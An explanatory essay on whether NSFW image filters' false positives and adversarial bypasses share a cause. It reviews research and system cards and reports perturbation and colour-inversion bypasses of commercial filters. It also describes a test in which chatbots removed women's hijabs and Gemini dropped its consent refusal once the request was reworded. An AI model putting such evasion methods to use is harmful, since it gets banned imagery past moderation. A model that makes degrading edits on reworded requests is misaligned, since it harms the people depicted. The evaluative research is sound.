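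Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such a network can do well on ordinary digits by relying on features that are too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. But a 3 drawn with thick strokes can have as many bright pixels as an 8. The number of bright pixels is therefore a surface feature that is hard to disturb, much like the amount of bare skin in a photograph.

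How far the argument applies to image filters depends on the size of the change. Suppose someone adds an explicit detail of 20 by 20 pixels to a picture of 224 by 224, changing each pixel value in that area by 0.5. If size means the square root of the summed squared changes, this change is as large as changing every pixel value in the picture by about 0.045. A filter trained to ignore all changes of that size would have to ignore the explicit detail.

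A perturbation can't add or remove visible nudity if it changes no pixel value by more than 0.01, the limit in UnsafeBench. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a filter that resists every perturbation within that limit and still classifies content correctly. Whether training produces such a filter depends on which features it favours. On images of digits, even networks trained with limits below 0.1 detected changes of meaning less often than the undefended network.

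### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase reliance on visible surface features. Many researchers had expected it to reduce reliance on surface features, since it discourages the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

For example, suppose a filter should output 1 for banned pictures and −1 for permitted ones. Its two inputs are a real sign of banned content and a surface cue. In the training pictures, both inputs always equal the right answer. The filter multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so any two weights that sum to 1 give the right answer for every training picture.

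Now let an attacker change the inputs, with a limit ε on the square root of the summed squared changes. The attacker can move the output by

ε × √(w₁² + w₂²)

This is ε when all the weight is on the real sign, but only about 0.71ε when the weight is split equally between the sign and the cue, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two inputs. Adversarial training therefore favours using the cue.

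If the limit applies to each input separately, the attacker can change both by the full amount. The output then moves by ε whether or not the filter uses the cue, so there is no reason to prefer the cue. That changes if the cue has a larger scale. If it takes the values 3 and −3, for example, a filter that uses only the cue needs a weight of 1/3, and the attacker can move its output by only ε/3.

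Moayeri and colleagues proved results of this kind for a linear model and then tested 20 adversarially trained networks. Ten were trained against perturbations limited in total size, as in the first case above, and ten against perturbations limited at each pixel. One test used objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same category or at random. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of background shows how much a network depends on a matching background.

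- With a total limit, nine of the ten networks had a larger gap than the corresponding ordinary network.
- With a limit per pixel, five of the ten did.
- The random backgrounds cost an ordinary ResNet-50 9.7% of its accuracy. They cost the version with the largest total limit 18.9%.

In a second test, on landbirds and waterbirds, all ten networks with a total limit and six of the ten with a limit per pixel had larger gaps than the ordinary networks.

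Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general, which complicates the comparison. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% loss classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the normally trained version. But lower general accuracy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. On blurred or noisy photographs, where the backgrounds still matched, adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their accuracy on ordinary photographs as other networks did, but they kept a smaller share on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions.

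A surface feature can even protect a network from perturbations. Moayeri and colleagues tinted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 red or green so that the tint partly predicted the category. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under attack, probably because a small perturbation can't remove a strong tint. The gain was up to four times as large as on unaltered pictures. The attacked pictures kept their tint, but visible editing could remove it.

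The evidence is weaker under the limit usually used in tests of safety filters, which restricts the change to each pixel. Under that limit, only about half of Moayeri and colleagues' networks relied more on backgrounds. Some of the others relied on them less, which the theory doesn't explain. But bare skin often fills much of a picture. If that makes it act as a cue with a larger scale, adversarial training could make a filter depend on it more, even with a limit per pixel.

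Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, add two conditions: how strongly a cue is correlated with the label, and whether the cue or the real feature is easier to separate into two groups. They trained a linear classifier on artificial data, perturbed the data to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the result. When each number could change only slightly and the correlation was moderate, the second classifier usually did better than the first on data without that correlation. When the correlation was very strong, the second classifier did better only if the real feature was easier to separate, and did worse if the cue was. Ordinary adversarial training on the same data gave similar results.

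An NSFW classifier may well fall into the unfavourable case. Bare skin is easy to detect and correlates strongly with the label in a training set that contrasts pornography with ordinary photographs. But nobody has measured how separable these features are in a real filter, and Wang and colleagues note that doing so is difficult.

### A direct test on nudity filters

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured both errors before and after adversarial training in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They built a filter that uses CLIP to find the most similar picture in a labelled collection and copies its label. They then replaced CLIP with a version trained to keep each perturbed picture's embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the unperturbed picture.

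The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The attacker had access to the CLIP model but not to the labelled collection or to the small classifier that LAION added to CLIP. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Filter | Safe pictures flagged | Unsafe pictures missed | Unsafe pictures missed after perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.6 | 0.6 | 95.8 |
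| Robust CLIP | 7.8 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| LAION classifier | 1.8 | 0.4 | 71.8 |
| LAION classifier plus robust CLIP | 10.4 | 0.2 | 9.0 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the bypasses, but false positives rose from 4.6% to 7.8%. The filter also missed more unaltered unsafe pictures, so a shift in strictness can't explain the increase. If the fragile patterns behind the bypasses had also caused most of the false positives, suppressing those patterns should have lowered the false positive rate.

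The combined filter in the last row is a cruder way of trading one error for the other. It flags a picture if either of its parts does, so it catches more perturbed pictures but also has the false positives of both. Croce and colleagues consider this acceptable for cleaning a large training collection, where missing an unsafe picture does more harm than discarding a safe one. The trade would be harder to justify on a social network.

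The result has limits. Adversarial training may have hidden a benefit by damaging CLIP in other ways. The safe pictures also seem to have been easy to classify, since LAION's classifier flagged only 1.8% of them, compared with 18.5% of the pictures of women that Leu and colleagues took from Conceptual Captions. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the robust filter relied more on faces or skin.

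Croce and colleagues also report some evidence for a shared cause. When people chose which of two pictures looked more like a third, the original CLIP matched their choice 87.2% of the time and the robust version 90.6%. The researchers suggest that adversarial training suppresses meaningless patterns and emphasises meaningful ones.

But pictures that look alike can mean different things, and a breast examination can look a lot like pornography. A second robust version, trained with ImageNet's category names, agreed with people even more often (92.3%) but was a much worse nudity filter. With a third label for suggestive pictures, it labelled 16.8% of the safe pictures pornographic, compared with 4.0% for the original CLIP and 7.2% for the first robust version. It also caught fewer of the unsafe pictures.

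### Different features from the same training

These results make sense if visible cues cause many of the false positives and fine patterns cause most of the invisible bypasses. Suppose a filter scores each picture by a weighted sum of two inputs between 0 and 1, the amount of bare skin and the strength of a faint pattern common in pornography. It flags any picture that scores 2 or more. The last three columns show the scores when the filter gives each input a weight of 2, or uses only one of them with a weight of 4.

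| Picture | Skin | Pattern | Both | Skin only | Pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit photograph | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6, flagged | 3.6, flagged | 3.6, flagged |
| The same photograph, perturbed | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8, passed | 3.6, flagged | 0, passed |
| Harmless nude | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.4, flagged | 3.6, flagged | 1.2, passed |
| Swimwear | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4, passed | 2.4, flagged | 0.4, passed |

Removing either feature from the filter fixes only one of the two errors. If the filter stops using the pattern, the bypass no longer works, but the filter still flags the harmless nude and now flags the swimwear too. If it stops using skin instead, it clears both pictures but can still be bypassed with the perturbation.

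A defender of the shared-cause claim can reply that skin and the faint pattern are both correlates the filter learned because they predicted the label in its training pictures. On this view, adversarial training fails because it removes one correlate while the filter can still use another. The remedy would be training pictures in which no correlate predicts the label.

Tramèr and colleagues give a mathematical version of this reply. In their model, one feature defines the label and the others are almost unrelated to it. If a dataset leaves out unusual examples, the other features become strongly correlated with the label. Some of them are fragile, so a classifier that relies on them is easy to fool with small changes. Another is very robust, and a classifier that relies only on it doesn't use the feature that defines the label. Leaving out the unusual examples causes both faults, and randomly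 varying the other features during training would prevent them.

This remedy only partly worked in practice. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks' labels matched people's more often on digits that had changed. But networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network. Rotation and shifting vary only a few irrelevant features, which don't include the number of bright pixels.

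*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) offers some support for a link between the two kinds of feature. It compares networks trained on adversarial perturbations with networks trained on plausible counterfactuals, which are realistic changes that move a picture into another category. The networks trained on perturbations relied heavily on backgrounds, which suggests that the perturbations carried information about a visible cue and not just meaningless patterns. The networks trained on counterfactuals relied more on the animal itself. On the group of bird pictures where networks did worst, they outperformed ordinarily trained networks by 12%.

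The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it changes the claim. Both errors may come from the training data without depending on the same feature, in which case a developer can't expect to fix one by fixing the other. The reply also needs to be supported by a test showing that better training pictures reduce both false positives and invisible bypasses in the same nudity filter.

Helbling and colleagues' pairs would be a good starting point because the safe and unsafe pictures share most of their visible features. But only the safe pictures went through editing software, which may have left faint traces. A filter could learn to treat those traces as a sign of safety, and anyone who added similar traces to an explicit picture might get it through. To prevent this, researchers could run the unsafe pictures through the same software without changing their content.

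## Filters that apply a written rule to the whole picture

Developers can also give a filter a written rule instead of having it infer one from labelled pictures. The rule can ban nudity except in art and medicine, an exception that a filter can't apply just by measuring bare skin. If relying on surface features causes filters both to flag harmless pictures and to miss banned ones, a filter that applies a written rule to the whole picture should make fewer of both errors.

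### Comparing a picture with phrases

Riccio and colleagues built a simple filter of this kind after further training had failed to stop nudity classifiers from flagging censored art. They wrote five phrases for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Nude Portraiture". The filter gives each phrase more weight the closer its CLIP embedding is to the picture's, then adds up the weights in each group. It labels the picture according to the group with the larger total.

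Suppose a painting has an average similarity of 0.27 to the art phrases and 0.22 to the pornography phrases. The totals are 1.35 and 1.10, so the painting passes. Stable Diffusion's filter measures only how close a picture is to banned concepts, so it might flag the same painting because 0.22 is too close.

The table compares the phrase method with the three NSFW classifiers, before and after further training. All figures are percentages.

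| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 5.3 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 27.8 |
| All three after further training | 36–42 | under 5 | under 5 |
| CLIP with phrases | 15.3 | 2.1 | 17.2 |

The phrase method reduced both errors only relative to the original Private Detector. Compared with the other classifiers, it flagged far less censored art but missed more than three times as much pornography. Riccio and colleagues didn't try giving one group of phrases more weight, so it's unclear whether the method could catch as much pornography as NudeNet and still flag less art.

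The paper suggests asking art experts for more phrases, for example about pose and lighting. But most of the pornography the method missed showed women in refined poses and lighting, so such phrases could let even more of it through. The method also has to label a photograph of a breast examination as either art or pornography, because those are its only two labels and none of its phrases describes medicine.

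The filter uses the same phrases for every picture, so they define what it looks for but add no information about where a particular picture came from. Because the method uses CLIP, small perturbations may well reverse its decisions, as they did for every CLIP-based filter in UnsafeBench. Riccio and colleagues didn't test this.

### How a model applies a written policy

A vision-language model can take a full policy as input, including its exceptions. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google describes a filter with 4 billion parameters that works in four steps:

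1. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings that the language model can process alongside words.
2. The developer adds a policy and asks whether the picture violates it. The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No".
3. The model processes the picture and the policy together and gives each possible first word a probability.
4. The filter combines the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score, which the developer compares with a threshold.

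If Y and N are the two probabilities, the score is

(Y^(1/T) + α) / (Y^(1/T) + N^(1/T) + 2α)

where raising T above 1 or α above 0 pulls the score towards 0.5. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is simply Y / (Y + N).

A clinical photograph might show a gloved hand examining a bare breast. Google's default policy on sexual content bans pictures of explicit or graphic sexual acts and gives pornography and erotic nudity as examples. The photograph shows nudity but no sexual act, and the gloves suggest a medical purpose. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.15 and "No" 0.75, the score is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.75), or about 0.17, and the photograph passes at a threshold of 0.5.

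If the developer then replaces the policy with one that bans all nudity, the probabilities might change to 0.90 and 0.05. The score would be 0.95, and the filter would flag the photograph. The verdict would change only because the policy did. An ordinary NSFW classifier would give the photograph the same score under both policies.

A filter can also over-block by correctly following its written policy. The policy that Qu and colleagues used for UnsafeBench lists nudity under sexual content and has a separate unsafe category for health, which covers the diagnosis and treatment of disease. Under that policy, the photograph would count as unsafe even if the patient were fully clothed.

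Google's policy is harder to apply because it doesn't define "erotic". The model has to learn what the word means from its training data, so it can again come to rely on surface features. If most of the nudes labelled erotic showed a woman's face, the model could treat the face as part of the meaning.

Some filters also explain their verdicts. LlavaGuard, for example, outputs a rating, then a category, then an explanation. Because the rating comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it. So even if the explanation mentions the gloves, a researcher would have to edit them out of the image and run the filter again to find out whether they affected the rating.

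### Training on one picture with two labels

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 5,466 labelled examples and trained this filter on 4,571 of them. The pictures came from the web and from an existing collection of morally good and bad scenes. Each of the policy's nine categories lists what pictures should not show and what they can show. Helff and colleagues warn that without the list of what is allowed, a model might ban all nudity, including educational and medical pictures.

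They also added training examples that make it harder for the filter to rely on the picture and ignore the policy. They took a picture labelled unsafe, changed the policy to permit the category it fell under, and changed the label to safe. The same picture was then unsafe under one policy and safe under the other, so the filter could not predict both labels from the picture alone.

This could have taught a model to pass any picture whose policy permits some category. Helff and colleagues therefore added examples in which the policy permitted up to three other categories but the picture was still unsafe. To get both kinds right, the model has to match the picture to the relevant part of the policy. However, the policies in these examples permit or forbid whole categories, so they don't test finer exceptions, such as permitting nudity only in a clinic.

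The next table shows results on the test pictures, in percent. Helff and colleagues published recall, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of unsafe pictures and the share of safe pictures classified correctly) and a combined score for policy changes. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Unsafe pictures missed | Safe pictures flagged | Correct after the policy permitted the category |
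|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.8 | 0.2 | 99 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion parameters | 70.8 | 7.6 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 10.2 | 82 |
| ImageGuard | 16.7 | 41.4 | 17 |
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 8.6 | 9.7 | 89 |

LlavaGuard started from the larger LLaVA-OneVision model. Training cut its miss rate from 71% to 9% and raised its false positive rate by about two percentage points. Lowering the threshold alone probably wouldn't have prevented so many misses while adding so few false positives. Both error rates were also much lower than those of ImageGuard, another vision-language model trained as a filter.

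The right answer in the last column is always "safe", so a model can score well there by passing almost everything, as the smallest model did with 99%. LlavaGuard's 89% means more because LlavaGuard also caught most of the unsafe pictures.

LlavaGuard also seems to use some context. When Helff and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, it assigned about 36,000 pictures to its category for weapons and substance abuse but rated only about 11,000 of them unsafe. Q16 had flagged more than 40,000 ImageNet pictures in all, and when they inspected its results, they found that Q16 didn't separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones. But they didn't measure either filter's error rate on ImageNet, and the main paper reports no test with perturbed pictures.

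### Borderline pictures and over-blocking

LlavaGuard looked much more cautious in a later test by Google. Google relabelled 603 pictures from three UnsafeBench categories under its own policies, which changed many labels from unsafe to safe. The table shows the percentage of permitted pictures that each model flagged.

| Model | Pictures permitted by the violence policy | Pictures permitted by the policy on dangerous content |
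|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.1 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3, before safety training | 42.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.5 | 7.7 |
| LlavaGuard with Google's policy | 59.9 | 31.4 |
| LlavaGuard with its own policy | 87.0 | 72.7 |

Some of the flags in the last row may be correct under LlavaGuard's own policy. In the row above, however, the model was given Google's policy and still flagged 60% of the pictures that the policy's violence rules permit. So a model can follow changes to the policy it was trained on and still apply an unfamiliar one badly. Google had an advantage in this comparison because it wrote the policies, labelled the pictures and trained its own model on those policies.

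ShieldGemma 2 had a higher rate on dangerous content, but it also caught every dangerous picture in the test, while Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini caught 80%. However, relabelling had left few dangerous pictures in the test.

The training data came mainly from pictures Google generated, about 10,000 for each policy with varied subjects, settings and artistic styles, and from 120,000 web pictures whose captions suggested a possible violation. A larger model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the pictures using the policies and a few examples.

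Google then added pictures made from borderline descriptions. It searched for descriptions that an earlier text filter had misjudged, according to a larger model. These include harmless cases that look banned and the reverse, so training on them should make the filter rely less on shortcuts. Google also trained a version without these pictures to measure their effect.

For each model, the table gives the percentage of unsafe pictures the model missed, followed by the percentage of safe pictures it flagged. The second percentage is approximate because it is calculated from the published precision and the share of unsafe pictures in the test.

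| Policy | Gemma 3 | ShieldGemma 2 without borderline pictures | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 12.1 / 16 | 8.6 / 10 | 10.3 / 8 |
| Dangerous content | 5.5 / 61 | 9.1 / 16 | 8.1 / 9 |
| Violence | 17.8 / 11 | 10.4 / 13 | 9.6 / 10 |

False positives and misses were both lower than Gemma 3's for sexual content and violence. The borderline pictures reduced both errors for dangerous content and violence, but for sexual content they reduced false positives and increased misses.

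These results are some of the best evidence for the claim that misses and false positives share a cause, because the same model improved on both when only its training pictures changed. But most of the benefit was in false positives. The test had about 500 pictures per policy, so training on the borderline pictures prevented only about three misses for dangerous content and one for violence. Google also generated the test pictures with a process similar to the one it used for the training pictures, which may have helped the model. *ShieldGemma 2* calls the filter robust but doesn't report a perturbation test.

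### Did training make PerspectiveVision robust?

Qu and colleagues did run one on PerspectiveVision, the filter they built by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench. Each training prompt listed some unsafe categories in random order. As with LlavaGuard, the training data also included unsafe pictures labeled "safe" because the prompt listed only categories they didn't violate.

On the held-out UnsafeBench pictures, PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. Across five other collections, PerspectiveVision averaged 0.836 and GPT-4V averaged 0.830. Three of those collections appear to contain only unsafe pictures, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On a collection with both safe and unsafe pictures, PerspectiveVision scored 0.557. Qu and colleagues didn't publish its misses and false positives separately, so readers can't tell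 whether both fell.

The robustness results look much better. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that survived perturbations of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

| Perturbation | LLaVA, web pictures | LLaVA, generated pictures | PerspectiveVision, UnsafeBench | PerspectiveVision, other generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.5 | 95.9 | 98.6 | 96.6 |
| FGSM | 78.4 | 64.8 | 96.0 | 91.2 |
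| DeepFool | 45.8 | 46.9 | 93.6 | 88.4 |
| PGD | 71.2 | 58.7 | 92.6 | 88.6 |
| Average | 72.5 | 66.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 |

The averages again include random noise, but leaving it out changes little. Even PerspectiveVision's lowest result is far above LLaVA's.

The filter may be less robust than this result suggests, because the test may not have suited it. Qu and colleagues computed new perturbations but kept the set-up and limits they had used for the untrained model. That set-up steered LLaVA's free text towards the opposite verdict. PerspectiveVision is trained to answer in a fixed format, with a safety label and a category, and the researchers don't report adapting the test to it.

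The results may also overstate PerspectiveVision's robustness. FGSM takes a single step, while PGD can take up to 100. The extra steps reduced robust accuracy on web pictures from 60.3% to 0.1% for LAION's classifier, but only from 96.0% to 92.6% for PerspectiveVision. PerspectiveVision may really resist small changes, or its gradients may have stopped giving the attack useful directions. This loss of useful gradients can happen when training makes a model very confident, because small changes then barely affect its output.

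The training used no perturbed pictures, so it doesn't obviously explain such strong resistance. It may have moved the pictures further from the decision boundary, which would be a real improvement. But the 95.2% is best read as an upper limit until someone repeats the test with a method designed for this model.

### Visible changes to commercial filters

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial services with simpler changes that need no access to a filter's internals. The services were Amazon Rekognition, Google's SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation, which is based on GPT-4o. The test started with 1,000 pornographic pictures. The table shows the percentage of each service's originally flagged pictures that it passed after the changes.

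| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour removed | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Colours inverted, as in a photographic negative | 44.0 | 6.3 | 8.1 |

The first two rows are evidence that none of the three services depends heavily on skin colour to recognise pornography. Removing colour completely defeats a filter that counts skin-coloured pixels, but it changed few of these services' verdicts. Amazon's service must rely on something that inversion disrupts, such as the usual pattern of light and shade on a body.

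Google's service was more stable than OpenAI's newer design under all three changes. But the study counted only pictures that went from flagged to passed, so a service that flags almost everything would look very stable. Alecci and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless pictures each service flags. Omni-moderation has fixed categories and doesn't take a customer's written policy, so the result is only indirect evidence about filters that do.

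### OpenAI's safeguards for image generation

A model that reasons about written policies is central to the safeguards on OpenAI's image generators. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers check the request before the generator runs, and a "safety reasoning model" then checks the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished picture.

OpenAI tested the system with requests written to produce banned pictures. An automated grader judged each result ten times and took the consensus. In thinking mode, the generator reasons and uses tools before it makes a picture.

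| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |

OpenAI also reports that about 99% of the results were safe in both modes. That figure is high partly because most of the pictures didn't break the policy in the first place. In thinking mode, the two checks together missed one in eight of the pictures that broke the policy. The generator turns many bad requests into harmless pictures in this mode, so the banned pictures that remain may be harder to recognise.

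The system checks both the request and the image, which makes it harder to bypass than a filter that checks only images. In standard mode, the request check caught 60 banned pictures that the image check missed. A faint perturbation in an uploaded picture wouldn't change the words of the request. A social network checking an upload has no request to check alongside it.

For the next version, OpenAI trained the reasoning model to consider the intent behind a request as well as the policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports the outcomes by policy area. The table gives percentages for one of its two models.

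| Policy area | Safe picture generated | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
| All areas | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |

The share of unsafe sexual pictures shown fell from 2.07% in the previous version to 0.52%, which is consistent with 4 pictures falling to 1 among 193 requests. OpenAI found no statistically significant change in unsafe pictures shown in any area.

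The system blocked 89% of the sexual requests but only 16% of the violent ones. The sexual requests may have been more explicit, or the filter may be stricter about sex. The figures don't show which explanation is right, because every block counts as a success. A blocked request that would have produced a harmless picture would still appear in the table as "unsafe generation blocked".

Neither card reports how often the system wrongly blocks permitted requests. The closest is a statement, without a number, that precision on biological risks is comparable to that of OpenAI's text filters. The cards show that OpenAI's system lets few banned pictures through in this test, but not whether it blocks fewer artistic or medical images than older filters. They also don't report tests with perturbed uploads.

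### Cost and accuracy

Running a reasoning model on every picture may be too slow and expensive for a platform that receives millions of them. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of text-only models that apply written policies, acknowledges this problem. For its internal version, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the model assesses. In some cases it also runs the model in the background so users don't have to wait.

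This arrangement reduces false positives but not misses. Suppose the fast classifier flags 90% of banned pictures and 5% of harmless ones. The slower model then flags 95% of the banned pictures it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they flag only 0.5% of harmless pictures, but they miss 14.5% of banned ones. A picture altered to get past the fast classifier never reaches the slower model, which might have caught it.

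Smaller models are a better answer. The smallest LlavaGuard has half a billion parameters and takes 0.075 seconds per picture on a single data-centre chip, compared with about 3 seconds for GPT-4V in 2024. It missed 13.3% of the unsafe test pictures, not much more than the 8.6% missed by the larger version. A platform with many rules may still need several checks per picture. ShieldGemma 2, for example, applies one policy at a time, although it can reuse much of the computation.

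Another objection is that reading a policy may be less accurate than learning from examples. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled texts can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. On OpenAI's internal test, the larger safeguard model got 46.3% right, the smaller one 43.6% and the company's internal reasoning model 52.2%. The scores look low because an answer counts only if it is right under every policy. If a model were right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, and its errors were independent, it would score about 48%.

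A trained classifier's advantage may not carry over to pictures from other collections. Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP's embeddings, using the same training pictures as PerspectiveVision. The classifiers scored slightly higher than PerspectiveVision on held-out UnsafeBench pictures (F1 of 0.859 against 0.844) but lower on five other collections (0.752 against 0.836). We would expect this pattern if the classifiers relied on a shortcut. But the difference on the other collections comes mostly from unsafe pictures they missed, because three of those collections seem to contain no safe pictures to flag wrongly.

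The trained classifier also needs new labels whenever the rule changes, while a developer can edit a written policy in minutes. For a stable rule with plenty of good labels, the trained classifier may still be the better choice.

### When the purpose is outside the picture

Even when a policy permits medical nudity, a filter can't determine from the photograph alone why someone took it, as the case of the San Francisco father showed. The filter needs other evidence, such as a caption, the conversation in which the picture was sent, or a record of where the picture came from.

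Anyone can write a false caption, so a filter has to check whether the caption fits the picture. Provenance records are harder to fake, but they show where a picture came from, not whether its use is harmless. OpenAI, for example, attaches signed metadata and an invisible watermark to its generated pictures, which can show that they came from its tools. Similar metadata from a museum or hospital could support an exception for art or medicine, but a father's phone could record only when and where he took the photograph.

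Human reviewers can ask for more information, but review helps only if they get it. Google's reviewers upheld the decision against the father, but the police, who had his messages, cleared him. A filter could at least flag a picture as inconclusive, and the platform could then ask the user for context before closing the account.

### When the written rule is superficial

A filter can apply its policy perfectly and still rely on a surface feature if the policy relies on one. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes a test that may show this, in which journalists at The Guardian asked several assistants to edit AI-generated portraits of women. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a dress.

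The answers from ChatGPT and Grok both set the limit at nudity. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress exposes the body. Grok's answer described the hijab edit as a simple change of clothing or hair, and offered to replace the dress with underwear.

The assistants applied the rule correctly if it is only meant to prevent nudity. But if it is meant to protect people from degrading edits made without their consent, exposed skin is a poor guide to which edits it should ban. For a woman who wears a hijab, a picture of her without it can be a serious violation. The Guardian ran the test after a French politician posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to show her without her hijab and long-sleeved dress.

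A rule about nudity blocks a medical illustration that harms nobody and allows an edit that humiliates someone. Nudity is a surface feature written into the policy itself, so neither better training pictures nor a more robust model would remove it.

Google's Gemini failed differently. It refused to remove the hijab on the grounds that it couldn't alter real people without their permission. But when the journalists asked it to make the woman look more "western", it generated a picture of her without the hijab. Its stated rule did cover consent, but rewording the request was enough to get around it, much as new opening words changed the answers of the chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested.

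The test used a few invented portraits, so it doesn't show how often the assistants would make such edits to photographs of real people. An assistant's explanation may also differ from what caused its answer. Researchers could check the cause by giving one model the same portraits and requests under two written policies, one that bans nudity and one that bans removing any clothing without the person's consent. If the model refused to remove the hijab only under the second policy, the wording of the first would be the problem. If it removed the hijab under both, it would be judging the edit by exposed skin regardless of the policy.
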